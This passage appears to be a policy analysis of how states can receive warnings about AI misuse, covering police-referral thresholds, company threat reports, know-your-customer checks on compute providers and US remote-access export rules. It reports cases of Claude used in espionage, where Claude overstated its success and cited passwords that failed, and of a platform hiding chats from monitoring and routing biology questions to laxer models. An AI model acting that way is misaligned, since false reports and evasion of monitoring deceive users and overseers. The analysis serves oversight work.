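Choosing a threshold for referring users to the police is largely a trade-off between dropping dangerous people and sending false alarms. If a company refers cases only after the full investigation, the police get a fairly reliable list, but the company drops 228 dangerous people. If it refers everyone not cleared by the first review, it drops only 120, but the police get twenty times as many false alarms.

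In a small country with 6 million of the users, police would get about 65 referrals a week if users were referred after the first review, and about 8 if they were referred after the full investigation. About 5 would be real in either case. If an officer needs two days to look into each person, the longer list would take up 26 officers full time and the shorter one three. Few small forces could spare 26 officers, and officers who find nothing twelve times out of thirteen will probably stop taking the warnings seriously.

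An officer could get through the longer list faster by first spending 15 minutes checking each name against police records of earlier visits, threats or weapons licences, for example. For 65 names, that would take about 16 hours a week. Only people with a worrying history, or whose messages are alarming in themselves, would need the two-day inquiry. This quick check makes it practical for a state to ask for a lower threshold, though probably not if its records are on paper in local police stations.

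The example is favorable to the companies because it applies the same error rates everywhere. Software and reviewers will probably make more mistakes in languages they handle badly. They could mistake a joke or song lyric in a minor language for a threat, or miss a real threat written in local slang. A small state could offer the companies a list of local expressions or a person for reviewers to consult.

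### What company threat reports tell a government

Besides individual referrals, governments can learn from the companies' threat reports. Anthropic's report of September 2026 covers seven areas: hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Anthropic selected the most notable cases from December 2025 to August 2026, so governments can't use them to estimate how common misuse is.

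The technical details are the most useful part for a national cybersecurity agency. Many of the cases include web domains, network addresses or the names of malicious programs. An agency can search for these in its own government's network records without any special relationship with Anthropic.

It is much harder to find out who the victims were. Anthropic reports that Chinese-speaking hackers, probably living in Changsha, obtained citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency. It does not name the country, so officials in the region can't tell whether they should check their own servers. Anthropic says that in all its hacking cases it shared intelligence with authorities "where appropriate", so it may have warned the agency privately, but that wording lets the company decide when sharing is appropriate.

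Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is no clearer on this point. A group that Anthropic considers Chinese state-sponsored used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including government agencies in several countries, and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the operation, closing accounts as it found them. It notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and coordinated with authorities, but the report doesn't name the organisations or the authorities. Notifying a victim also doesn't ensure that its government finds out. A chemical company may prefer to keep a break-in quiet, and then the national cybersecurity agency can't warn similar companies.

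Anthropic sometimes names the country. It found that a platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia was using Claude to run about a thousand fake accounts on X and to profile voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies. It links the platform to a technology company in Istanbul. Anthropic removed the account, but in its description of the case it doesn't mention warning anyone in Malaysia.

Choosing whom to warn would have been awkward. The people behind the platform had sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, apparently without success, and one request was for a million artificial views on the prime minister's account. Neither fact shows that the regulator or the prime minister knew about the fake accounts, but a company might reasonably hesitate to send evidence to an agency named in it.

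Account locations can also point to the wrong country. According to Anthropic, the Chinese AI company Moonshot secretly passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Most of the accounts appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Anthropic does not mention telling either country. A warning might have led police there only to rented servers, but those could have helped them find local businesses that help hide such traffic.

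Anthropic withholds the most detail in its five biology cases, including the countries, the research institutions, and some of the organisms and techniques. It does this because the people involved are working scientists. It does not claim that they intended harm, and it fears that naming them could endanger them. This caution seems justified, since Anthropic examined 30 days of activity connected to institutions in states it regards as adversaries and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

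In one of the biology cases, a classifier blocked a grant application for work that could make the chikungunya virus more dangerous. This led to the discovery of a platform that gave dozens of life scientists in blocked countries covert access to Claude. The platform hid their conversations by using a service with zero data retention, where the provider keeps no record of the content. Anthropic closed the accounts and told government authorities, which it did not name. The operator returned within days. It also began sending biology questions to other companies' models that were more likely to answer.

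The work had state support, so that government would have learned little from a warning. A warning would have been more useful to neighbouring states, since an altered virus released by accident could reach them first. Anthropic could have sent their health ministries a confidential notice that described the type of research and its location without naming the scientists.

According to Sophia (2026), OpenAI described in February 2026 a fake dating service that used ChatGPT to target Indonesian men and probably cheated hundreds of them a month. OpenAI's report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, notes that such groups seldom stick to one platform and may use several AI models. Indonesian police would therefore need to combine OpenAI's account records with payment details and records from other platforms. They could start only with a private referral, because the published summary does not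 identify suspects.

### The clearinghouse for child-abuse reports

A large international system already exists for reporting child sexual abuse material. US law requires online companies to report any they discover to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American non-profit. NCMEC reviews the reports and sends them to law enforcement agencies, as OpenAI explains in a 2025 report on child safety. Many go to police abroad, because many of the users are outside the United States. This lets a foreign police force deal with one sender instead of dozens of companies.

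According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, the company alone filed 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day. This is not a count of offenders, because several reports can concern the same user or image and the total includes follow-up reports. NCMEC's figures show 20.5 million reports from all companies in 2024. About 67,000 of those involved generative AI, up from 4,700 a year earlier.

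The quality of reports has not kept up with their number. Stanford Internet Observatory researchers who interviewed police and company staff found in 2024 that many reports lacked information the police needed and that officers struggled to pick out the urgent ones. The legal duty to report makes this worse, because a company can be penalized for failing to report but not for sending a poor report.

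Violence would be harder to handle this way. An abuse image is illegal in itself, and software can often recognise it as a copy of a known file, but a violent message has to be judged by what the writer intends to do. A law requiring companies to forward every suspicious conversation would give them good reason to send the 1.2 million false alarms in the example above and leave others to sort them.

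The single gateway is still worth copying, especially for small states. A clearinghouse could use one form for all companies, combine warnings about a person who uses both ChatGPT and Claude, and employ people who know which police force covers which town. But if it were in the United States, foreigners' private conversations would pass through another American organisation. A regional body would avoid that, but it would first have to persuade the American companies to take part.

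### Designing a warning channel

A state without a clearinghouse has to negotiate with each company over when the company will send a warning, who receives it, how fast it arrives and what the police report back.

The threshold for reporting should depend on the crime. OpenAI's test of imminent physical harm makes some sense for shootings, but the Indonesian dating scam would never have met it, no matter how many men lost their savings. For fraud, a state could ask companies to report any operation that seems to have more than a certain number of victims in the country. For hacking, it could ask them to report any operation that targets one of its public bodies. The Government of British Columbia (2026) wants Canada's federal government to set clear reporting thresholds for all AI companies, which would at least stop each company from setting its own.

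There could be two thresholds for warnings about violence. The company would telephone at once about anyone who appears ready to act. It would send less certain cases in a weekly list for a quick check against police records. Van Rootselaar's account might have belonged on that list in June 2025.

Companies should normally send warnings to the single contact office that a state names when it reviews its powers. The office needs someone on duty at all hours who can reach the local police, because a warning about a remote town is of little use if it goes unread over a weekend. The office could also receive reports of incidents caused by the companies' own AI agents. A second body, perhaps an electoral commission or a data protection authority, should receive warnings in cases that involve part of the government.

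Some governments should not receive warnings about certain users. Anthropic has closed accounts that it links to a Chinese municipal cyber police unit and to Iranian security agencies, which were using Claude to monitor their countries' citizens. It also closed the account of a consultant who built a surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service. A company that sent chat excerpts to such agencies could expose a dissident to them. It would have to limit referrals to these countries to something like an immediate threat to life, and in the worst cases send none.

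A deadline of a few hours is reasonable when somebody's life may be in danger, and the written details can follow. Deadlines are harder to set for break-ins, because an early warning can help the victim but may be wrong. During Anthropic's ten-day investigation of the espionage campaign, a victim warned early could have changed its passwords. But Claude's messages to the hackers often exaggerated its success and sometimes reported obtaining passwords that did not work, so a rushed warning based on the chats alone might report a break-in that never happened. The same problem might explain part of the disagreement in Mexico, where agencies found no trace of breaches that Gambit had listed. The sensible solution is to send an early notice marked as unconfirmed and correct it later.

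Police can easily neglect to give feedback because they gain nothing from it immediately, but without it the company can't learn how many of its referrals were mistaken. The police could mark each warning as a real danger, a false alarm, a duplicate or a person they could not find, without revealing details of an investigation. After six months, both sides could look at the totals and adjust the threshold for referrals. The public should see totals too. OpenAI's transparency page gives the number of child-abuse reports and the number of emergency requests from governments (28 in the first half of 2026), but it has no figure for violence referrals, so Canadians can't use it to tell whether the new criteria have changed anything.

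Outside investigators can also send information to AI companies. Anthropic discovered a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a group that investigates Russian activity abroad. Police who find a suspicious script on a fraud victim's phone could send it to the AI companies and ask whether it matches anything the companies have seen.

### The surveillance objection

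Such warnings depend on companies examining private conversations. When OpenAI first described its reviews, the German news site heise online reported in *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with* that it had asked whether the company scans every chat. OpenAI has since confirmed that automated systems analyse users' content and behaviour "at scale".

Critics can fairly object that a company is searching the conversations of more than a billion people, almost none of whom are suspected of anything, and passing some of the results to the police. The police would normally need a warrant for a search like that. The searches may also harm some of the people who most need help. Someone with violent thoughts may talk to a chatbot because it seems private, and may stop if the conversation could lead to a police visit. In the small-country example, the police would receive the names of about 60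 harmless people every week under the lower threshold. Meanwhile, a careful criminal can switch to an open-weight model that no company monitors.

Defenders of referrals reply that companies already scan conversations to enforce their own rules. A referral reveals a conversation to the police but requires no extra scanning. OpenAI also limits its reviewers' access to user information, and only a few cases reach the police. In some places, therapists also may or must break confidentiality when a patient seriously threatens someone.

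This reply is convincing for a high threshold, since few people would want a company to keep quiet about a user who has named a victim and a date. It is less convincing for the weekly list, because a therapist knows the patient, while a reviewer may have spent only five minutes reading a stranger's translated messages. A state that wants the lower threshold should therefore accept limits on what it does with the names. The police could delete each name within days if the records check finds nothing, and a law could bar them from using the chats to investigate minor offences. A company would have a clear reason to stop sending the list if the police broke those rules.

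## Checking who rents computing power and what they do with it

When someone rents chips to run an open-weight model, no AI company sees the prompts, but the cloud provider can ask who the customer is. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) sets out an early, detailed plan for such checks, building on the rules banks follow to catch money launderers and on a suggestion by Microsoft.

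One proposal was for the US government to require providers to check any customer that rents enough computing power to train a model as large as the leading ones. Few customers would ever come near that level, so it would be practical for providers to check those who did.

### The checks, step by step

With some reordering, the plan works like this:

1. Identify the customer. The provider collects the company's name, proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number and list of directors, and compares them with government registries.
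2. Find the ultimate owner, meaning any person who has substantial control of the company or at least 25 per cent of it. The provider records each owner's date of birth, nationality, home address and official identity number.
3. Ask what the computing power is for, and whether the customer will rent any of it to others.
4. Rate the risk. Warning signs include a name on a sanctions list, money from an unclear source, strong links to a country of concern, and a request for far more computing power than the leading models need.
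5. Keep monitoring. The provider adds up the customer's usage, with alerts at 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold, and looks for activity that doesn't fit the stated purpose.
6. Keep records of sales and refusals for later investigations.
7. Report any customer that matches a high-risk profile set by the government.
8. Refuse customers whom the law bars, and cut off any that reach the threshold without completing the checks.

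The first two steps are easy for an honest company because it has already given its bank the same documents. For a customer that may be hiding something, Heim and colleagues suggest what banks call enhanced due diligence, which can include paying for an intelligence report on the customer's owners. Such checks would be reasonable for a contract worth tens of millions of dollars but excessive for someone renting one chip for a weekend.

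The third step is much weaker. A customer can say it is building a medical chatbot, and the provider usually can't check the code. Some providers offer "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to see a customer's data. The customer's stated purpose is still useful, because if it doesn't match what the provider later observes, the provider has a reason to ask more questions.

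The warning signs in the fourth step suit the US government, whose main concern is China. A state receiving help would need its own list. If its main problem is online fraud, for example, a payment from a bank account that police have linked to a scam should matter more than a director's nationality. Nationality is also a poor warning sign in general, because it will flag many ordinary researchers and businesses.

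Banking also shows why enforcement matters. US regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the government fined the Bank of Boston $500,000, though customers also became better at evading them. A state that copies the checks without paying anyone to inspect compute providers should expect few providers to comply.

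### The US proposal of 2024

The United States came close to making some of these checks compulsory. In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write rules that would make American cloud companies verify their foreign customers. The order followed the SolarWinds hack, in which attackers linked to Russia broke into US government networks. According to *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024), the work stalled early in the Biden administration because the industry objected. In October 2023 President Biden revived it with an order that also covered foreigners who train very large AI models, initially those needing more than 10^26 operations.

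The outcome was *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposed rule published on 29 January 2024 by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs US export controls.

Providers would have had to collect names, addresses, payment details, phone numbers and network addresses from foreign customers and their owners. As The National Law Review explains, an owner was anyone with substantial control or a 25 per cent stake, the same test as Egan and Heim's. Providers would have had to keep the records for at least two years after a customer closed or last used the account, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb.

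When a foreign customer wanted to train a large model, the provider would also have told the government how much computing power the job would use, when it would start and finish, and how well the customer protected itself against hackers. The government could then have ordered the provider to close a dangerous customer's account or refuse to open one.

Egan and Heim's plan would have covered only the largest customers, wherever they came from, while the proposal required identity checks on every foreign customer, however small, and none on Americans. Egan and Heim had also suggested combining light checks for everyone with thorough ones above the threshold, which seems better than either plan alone.

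The proposal would have helped host states less than they might expect because, according to the law firm Kelley Drye, the Commerce Department did not intend it to cover foreign subsidiaries of US cloud providers. If an American company ran its Jakarta data centre through an Indonesian subsidiary, the checks might not have applied there.

Officials expected to issue a final rule by the end of 2024, but they do not seem to have done so. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. By then Trump had revoked Biden's order but not his own 2021 order, so the Commerce Department still had part of its legal basis for the rule.

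Parts of the eight-step procedure for checking cloud customers have survived elsewhere. Nvidia requires some checks by contract, and the US export rule of November 2026 requires chip suppliers to ask whether a foreign data centre's customers come from restricted countries, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). No government seems to have adopted the full procedure as law.

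### Telling training from inference

A provider that can't read a customer's data can still learn something about the computing job. The most useful distinction is between training, in which a model learns from a large body of data, and inference, in which a finished model answers requests. Heim and Egan's December 2023 advice to the Commerce Department lists several differences between the two that a provider can measure from outside.

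| What the provider measures | Large training run | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Arrangement of the chips | Thousands in one cluster with very fast links | Small groups, possibly in different data centres |
| Traffic to and from the cluster | Little | A steady flow to many addresses |
| Activity over the day | Fairly constant, apart from faults | Often drops when users are asleep |
| Traffic between chips | Regular bursts across the whole cluster | Mostly within each small group |

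The regular bursts occur because chips that train a model together must repeatedly exchange their results. Providers already collect much of this information to keep their machines running well. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers, large and small, and found that the providers often used such measurements to understand what customers were doing.

Software can do some of the sorting. In a test that Heim and colleagues describe, researchers trained a program on measurements from more than 3,000 jobs run on AI chips. It identified, with 95 per cent accuracy, which of ten model designs a job used. Other researchers got similar results for scientific computing jobs, in some cases from electricity use alone. Classifying jobs by electricity use could help colocation operators, though they would probably need much finer readings than a monthly bill provides.

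These results are encouraging but not conclusive. Recognising a model's design is a different task from telling training from inference. The researchers also ran most of the jobs themselves, on a few types of hardware, and presumably nobody was trying to disguise anything. A real customer could make training look like inference by adding useless traffic or pausing the chips at night, although this would slow the training and cost money.

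Even a 5 per cent error rate is high for a reporting system. Suppose a provider runs 1,000 large jobs a year and should report 20 of them. A program that is right 95 per cent of the time would flag 19 of the 20, along with 49 harmless ones. It would be better to discard every job too small to matter, then use the program only to choose which customers to question.

### INF Tech's 2,304 chips in Jakarta

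The size of a job is easier to establish than its type:

Training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that it achieves in practice. The provider knows the number of chips and the time from its bills and can look up the speed, so utilisation is the only part of the calculation it has to estimate. Heim and Egan assume 40 per cent. They calculate that, at that rate, 48,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would take 60 days to perform 10^26 operations and would cost about $350 million to rent at $5 per chip-hour.

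A real rental in Indonesia shows what the formula can and can't reveal. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* summarizes a Wall Street Journal investigation into INF Tech, a Shanghai company that develops AI for finance and health. Nvidia could not sell Blackwell chips to China. After INF Tech agreed to be the customer, the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison bought 32 racks of 72 chips each, or 2,304 chips, for about $100 million. It had installed them in Jakarta by October 2025.

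Lawyers told the newspaper that the deal was legal, and neither INF Tech nor Indosat was on the Entity List, the US trade blacklist. INF Tech says it does no military research and complies with US export controls. Indosat's chief executive says all foreign customers, whether American or Chinese, are subject to the same regulation.

The racks are Nvidia's GB200 model, whose specification is easy to misread. Nvidia rates each rack at 360 × 10^15 operations per second for the 16-bit numbers commonly used in training, or 5 × 10^15 per chip. That rating assumes that half of the numbers are zeros the chip can skip, which is rarely true in training, so the realistic top speed per chip is 2.5 × 10^15. "GB200" is also the name of a module containing two of these chips, so mistaking the module's speed for a single chip's adds another factor of two to the error.

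At 40 per cent utilisation, the calculation is:

2,304 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.4 = about 2.3 × 10^18 operations per second

10^25 ÷ (2.3 × 10^18) = about 4.3 million seconds, or 50 days

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, so this rental is large enough to interest a regulator. The customer would reach that threshold in 67 days at 30 per cent utilisation, or in 40 days at 50 per cent. A cautious provider could assume that the chips always run at full speed, in which case the customer would reach it on the twentieth day.

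The choice of threshold makes far more difference than utilisation. At 40 per cent, Egan and Heim's alerts would come on these days:

| Stage | If the threshold is 10^25 | If the threshold is 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| First alert (50%) | Day 25 | Day 251 |
| Second alert (80%) | Day 40 | Day 402 |
| Threshold | Day 50 | Day 502 |

Under the higher threshold, the one in Biden's order, INF Tech could use every chip for more than 16 months before the checks became compulsory. Thresholds also become outdated as developers learn to train equally good models with fewer operations, so Egan and Heim recommend reviewing thresholds regularly.

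The formula gives only the maximum amount of computation a customer could have done. INF Tech might have used the chips entirely for inference, or for many small experiments. Egan and Heim estimate that developing a model can take two to four times as much computing power as the final training run. A company that did all its development on these chips might therefore need 100 to 200 days to produce a model trained with 10^25 operations.

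The identity checks would have turned up information that the formula can't. INF Tech's founder, Qi Yuan, is an American citizen who also heads the AI institute at Fudan University, and the university reportedly had representatives at the negotiations. Under Egan and Heim's plan, links like these would probably lead to a report to the government but not a refusal. Indosat bought the racks from a server maker whose parent company is one-third owned by Inspur, a blacklisted Chinese company, according to PC Gamer. A check on the customer would miss this because it covers who rents the chips, not who sold them.

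The 2024 US proposal would not have applied to the rental, as far as its published terms show. Indosat owned the machines, is not an American cloud provider, and was not acting as a reseller for one in this deal.

### Harmful jobs that are too small to notice

A threshold high enough to exclude ordinary customers will miss most of the misuse that police in an assisted state deal with. Suppose a fraud gang rents eight of these chips in Jakarta and runs a chatbot on them for 30 days. At 40 per cent utilisation, the chips would perform about 2 × 10^22 operations, or 0.2 per cent of 10^25. A threshold low enough to catch the gang would not be useful, because it would also catch every small company and university group that rents a single server.

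Egan and Heim note that some smaller models already raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons or help with targeted hacking, and say that governments need other safeguards against them. Light identity checks on every customer would give the police a name to start from once a victim complains, but they wouldn't detect the fraud while it was happening.

### How customers get around the checks

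The simplest disguise is a shell company, which is legally registered but does little or no real business. In the provider's records, it might appear as a new firm with a huge order, one director, an address shared with hundreds of other companies, and bills paid by someone else. Visiting the address can help, as when reporters found that Megaspeed's Indonesian arm was not on the tenant list at its stated address, according to The Straits Times' *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (2026).

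Several providers working together may notice that five apparently unrelated customers share a director or phone number. Governments can add information from their own records. For example, a company registry in Singapore may list the owner of a business that rents chips in Malaysia. Egan and Heim hoped that a new US rule requiring companies to report their owners would also help, but the US Treasury dropped the requirement for American companies in March 2025.

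Resellers create a different gap. They buy computing power in bulk and rent it to their own customers, so the original provider has verified the reseller but may know nothing about those customers. The provider's records might show one company apparently running dozens of unrelated jobs, with connections from all over the world. Only the reseller can match each job to a customer. Combining its customer list with the provider's usage records would fill the gap, if the reseller has checked its customers properly.

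The 2024 proposal addressed this by making American providers responsible for their foreign resellers' checks, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) explains. A provider would have had to close the account of any reseller that failed to carry out the checks. The trade group i2Coalition (2024) objected that the proposal did not account for which companies had access to customer information. The objection is reasonable, but it is also a good argument for putting the duty directly on resellers.

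A customer can also divide its work among providers. If the alert threshold is 10^25 operations, a customer that needs that many can buy a quarter from each of four providers, and none of them will get an alert. When US banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, bank customers similarly split large deposits into smaller ones.

Splitting work across companies is harder with AI than with cash. A single large training run needs chips with very fast links between them, so spreading it across four companies' data centres would slow it badly. But a developer could easily send its early experiments or small models elsewhere and keep one cluster for the main run.

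Pooling data would help most with this kind of evasion. Competitors can't freely exchange customer lists, partly because US antitrust law restricts what they share, but a technique called private set intersection lets them find the customers they have in common without learning anything about the rest. In one version, each provider scrambles its list with a secret key and sends it to the other, which scrambles it again with its own key. The order of scrambling doesn't affect the result, so a customer on both lists ends up with the same code.

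The providers would have to compare owners and payment details as well as company names, since a careful customer would use a different shell company for each account. The alert level for the comparison would also have to be low, because at 25 per cent each, none of the four providers would otherwise have a reason to look.

Heim and Egan suggest a cruder check, in which providers would tell the government every six months how much computing power customers in each region had bought, without naming the customers. A sudden rise in orders just below the threshold could be a sign that somebody was splitting a larger order to stay under the limit.

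Colocation leaves the fewest records. If a tenant brings its own servers, as Speedmatrix reportedly did in Johor, there may be no cloud provider to check the customer. The building's operator has a lease, a power bill and perhaps a list of people allowed inside. The 2024 proposal covered servers that a provider reserved for one customer, but it is doubtful that the proposal covered machines the customer owned. Sharing data between cloud companies wouldn't help. A host state would have to combine customs records of the imported chips with the lease and then question the tenant about its users.

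### Getting the results to a host state

A host state with no scheme of its own can still benefit from checks that others carry out, but only if someone is required to send it the results. The results could reach it by several routes.

The easiest option is to ask local data centres for information they already have to collect. Indonesia could require them, as a condition of their operating licence, to send its officials a copy of whatever they tell American chip suppliers about their customers. This would add very little work for the data centres. According to CNA's *US AI chip export curbs*, M Habib Abiyan Dzakwan, a researcher at the Centre for Strategic and International Studies in Jakarta, has urged the government to examine import data to learn who uses AI chips and which data centres run them. The import data and the customer records would be much more useful together.

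The state depends on foreign governments for information about chips elsewhere. Allison and Triolo suggest that AI developers could report large training runs to their own national governments, which would share selected information under agreed rules. Cloud companies would only confirm that developers had reported. This would suit France or Japan, which have developers and officials to receive their reports. An assisted state with neither would have little to exchange. The agreement would therefore have to entitle it to notices about customers and data centres on its territory without requiring anything equivalent in return.

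A state could ask its financial intelligence unit, the office that receives banks' reports of suspicious transactions, to receive reports about rented computing power too. These units already deal with shell companies and hidden owners every day, and the Egmont Group connects the units of 166 jurisdictions. Their staff would need help with chips and training runs, but these are easier to teach than financial investigation.

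A useful notice would give the customer's name and owners, the site, the number and type of chips, the dates, and the reason for the warning. It should also cover refusals, because a customer that one provider turns away will probably try another, perhaps a smaller local company, and only the host state can warn all of them. Providers would need a contract clause that lets them share this information, or customers could sue them for breaking confidentiality.

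### Cost, privacy and customers who leave

Cloud companies worry that the checks will become as expensive as those in banking, where American institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on fighting financial crime in 2022. Heim and Egan reply that banks must check every customer, while a threshold of 10^26 operations would affect very few. They add that anyone renting more than about 512 AI chips usually has to negotiate with the provider, which has its own reasons to check that the customer can pay.

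This is a good answer for a scheme with a high threshold, but not for the 2024 proposal, which would have required identity checks on every foreign account. It is also incomplete for an assisted state, which has to pay for inspectors. The US unit that oversees banks' reports had a budget of $229 million and funding for 350 staff in 2024. A country with a dozen large data centres would need only a small fraction of that money and staff.

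As defenders of the checks point out, providers can measure a job's size from billing records without opening any files. Identity checks intrude more on privacy because they require home addresses and identity numbers. If providers pool this information, one provider's mistake could get an innocent customer refused everywhere. Customers should be able to see the reason for a refusal and appeal it, and providers should ask questions about a match between their lists before refusing anyone.

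Trade secrets are a more serious concern when the reports go to another country's government. A rival could learn a good deal about a company's plans from a report that it will train a model of a certain size in March. According to Allison and Triolo, a group of French experts warned President Macron that the US checks could threaten privacy and trade secrets and "reinforce American dominance". Allison and Triolo suggest reporting to the developer's own government first, which would ease this fear. Officials could also receive a size range instead of an exact figure, and ask for details of the model only when they had a reason to.

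The last objection is that customers will go elsewhere. SIIA (2024), an American software industry association, warned that the proposal would make US cloud companies less competitive abroad. Heim and Egan accept that this could happen over time, and that American companies might transfer foreign data centres to new owners to escape the rules. But they argue that customers can't all leave quickly, because some countries' laws restrict where data may go and distant data centres respond more slowly.

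Those limits matter less for training than for a service whose users expect quick responses, since a model can be trained almost anywhere with enough chips. INF Tech found its chips in Jakarta. If Indonesia alone had required strict checks, the company might have found them in Johor, Malaysia, less than two hours away by air. Strict checks in one country may therefore just send a suspicious customer to another. Neighbouring states could leave such a customer with fewer places to go by agreeing on the same minimum checks and warning one another about customers who have been refused.

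## Restricting cloud access through the supplier state's export rules

A supplier state can impose one minimum standard on many host states at once, because their data centre operators all want its chips. The United States did this in November 2026. It can't directly cut off a Chinese customer of a data centre in Johor, but US export law still covers a controlled chip after it has left the country. An operator that ignores the law may be unable to buy more chips or may be put on the US Entity List, so it has a strong reason to cut off the customer.

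### Why renting out chips was not an export

The Bureau of Industry and Security first advised in January 2009 that renting out computing power is not an export, because the provider ships nothing, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wiley. The bureau repeated the advice in 2014. It took a similar view of software, which foreigners could use on an American server as long as they couldn't download it.

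The advice mattered much more after October 2022, when the United States began tightening its controls on AI chips. From 17 November 2023, companies needed a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The wording left unclear whether a chip was "for" a Chinese company if a Malaysian company bought it to rent to that company. Many companies evidently assumed that it wasn't. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips, according to The National Law Review.

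### The AI Diffusion Rule and what followed it

The Biden administration tried to control chips worldwide in its last week in office. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, would have sorted countries into tiers with different licensing terms and controlled exports of the parameters of some advanced models. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described one aim as making sure that "the world’s AI runs on American rails".

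The rule never came into use. After protests from the industry and US allies, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The promised replacement took eighteen months.

In the meantime, the Commerce Department addressed remote access for at least one product, Nvidia's H200 chip. In January 2026 it set conditions for selling the chip to China, which required buyers to screen their own customers so that barred parties could not use the chips remotely (Federal Register, 2026). China and Macau together could receive no more than half as many H200s as American customers did, and an independent laboratory had to test every shipment before it left the United States.

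The Diffusion Rule's abandonment had also left companies unsure whether the 2023 licence requirement still applied, because the rule had moved part of it to another section of the regulations. On 31 May 2026 the Bureau confirmed that the requirement still applied. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau* (2026), a Chinese group's subsidiary needed a licence even if it operated outside China. A company in Shanghai could not avoid the rule by ordering chips through its Singapore office. It was still unsettled whether the company could rent them there.

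### Section 744.24

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. As an interim final rule, it binds companies while the public can still comment. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, which WilmerHale sees as a sign that government agencies disagreed over whether to issue it.

The main new clause, section 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations, requires a licence to export advanced AI chips to a data centre, or to pass them on later, if the sender knows that the data centre gives or will give restricted companies access to more than 12 million units of computing power. Restricted companies here are those with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026)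 lists 24 embargoed countries, including China, Russia and Iran but also Cambodia, Iraq and Lebanon.

The units are total processing performance (TPP), the US export rules' measure of a chip's power:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers

An operation here is one multiplication or one addition. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, and its B200 about 4,500 trillion, so the threshold works out as follows:

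H100: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP, and 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

B200: 4,500 × 8 = 36,000 TPP, and 12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 = 333.3

An operator therefore passes the threshold with its 758th H100 or its 334th B200. The National Law Review has also converted the threshold into chip counts for other hardware.

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
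| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

This is a low threshold. The Diffusion Rule would have let each customer buy chips totalling 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. In May 2025 the Bureau told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. The 758 H200s needed to reach the threshold draw only about half a megawatt at 700 watts each, excluding cooling and other equipment. The 32 racks that Indosat bought for INF Tech in Jakarta total roughly 83 million TPP, about seven times the threshold. Five of those racks would exceed it, and would cost some $16 million at the price Indosat paid.

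### What the threshold catches and misses

The threshold catches a customer long before it could train one of the largest models. For 16-bit numbers, 12 million TPP is 750,000 trillion operations per second. If the chips achieve 40 per cent of their top speed, the time needed for 10^25 operations, the level at which the EU presumes a systemic risk, is:

10^25 ÷ (7.5 × 10^17 × 0.4) = about 33 million seconds, or 386 days

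A Chinese developer that stays below the threshold can therefore still do useful work, such as adapting an existing model or running one for its customers, but it would need more than a year to reach 10^25 operations.

TPP measures how fast chips can work, not how long someone uses them. As the clause reads, a company that rents 800 H100s for a weekend is over the threshold, while one that rents 750 for five years is under it, even though the second company could do far more computation.

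The clause also doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, because nobody has exported the chips in them. The Chinese company that needs a licence to use 800 H100s in Johor could rent the same number in Virginia without triggering this rule, although other US laws might stop it.

A developer could avoid this threshold too by splitting the work among providers. If it rented 700 H100s from each of four unconnected companies, none of them would reach 12 million TPP.

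The clause explicitly exempts "commercial recommender systems", programs that choose which products or videos to show a user. The customer must use the chips only for such systems, and the supplier must report the arrangement to the Bureau. A system that produces new text, images or software doesn't qualify. But Katten notes that the rule's introduction seems to require operators serving recommender systems to get a licence after 90 days, which would contradict the exemption.

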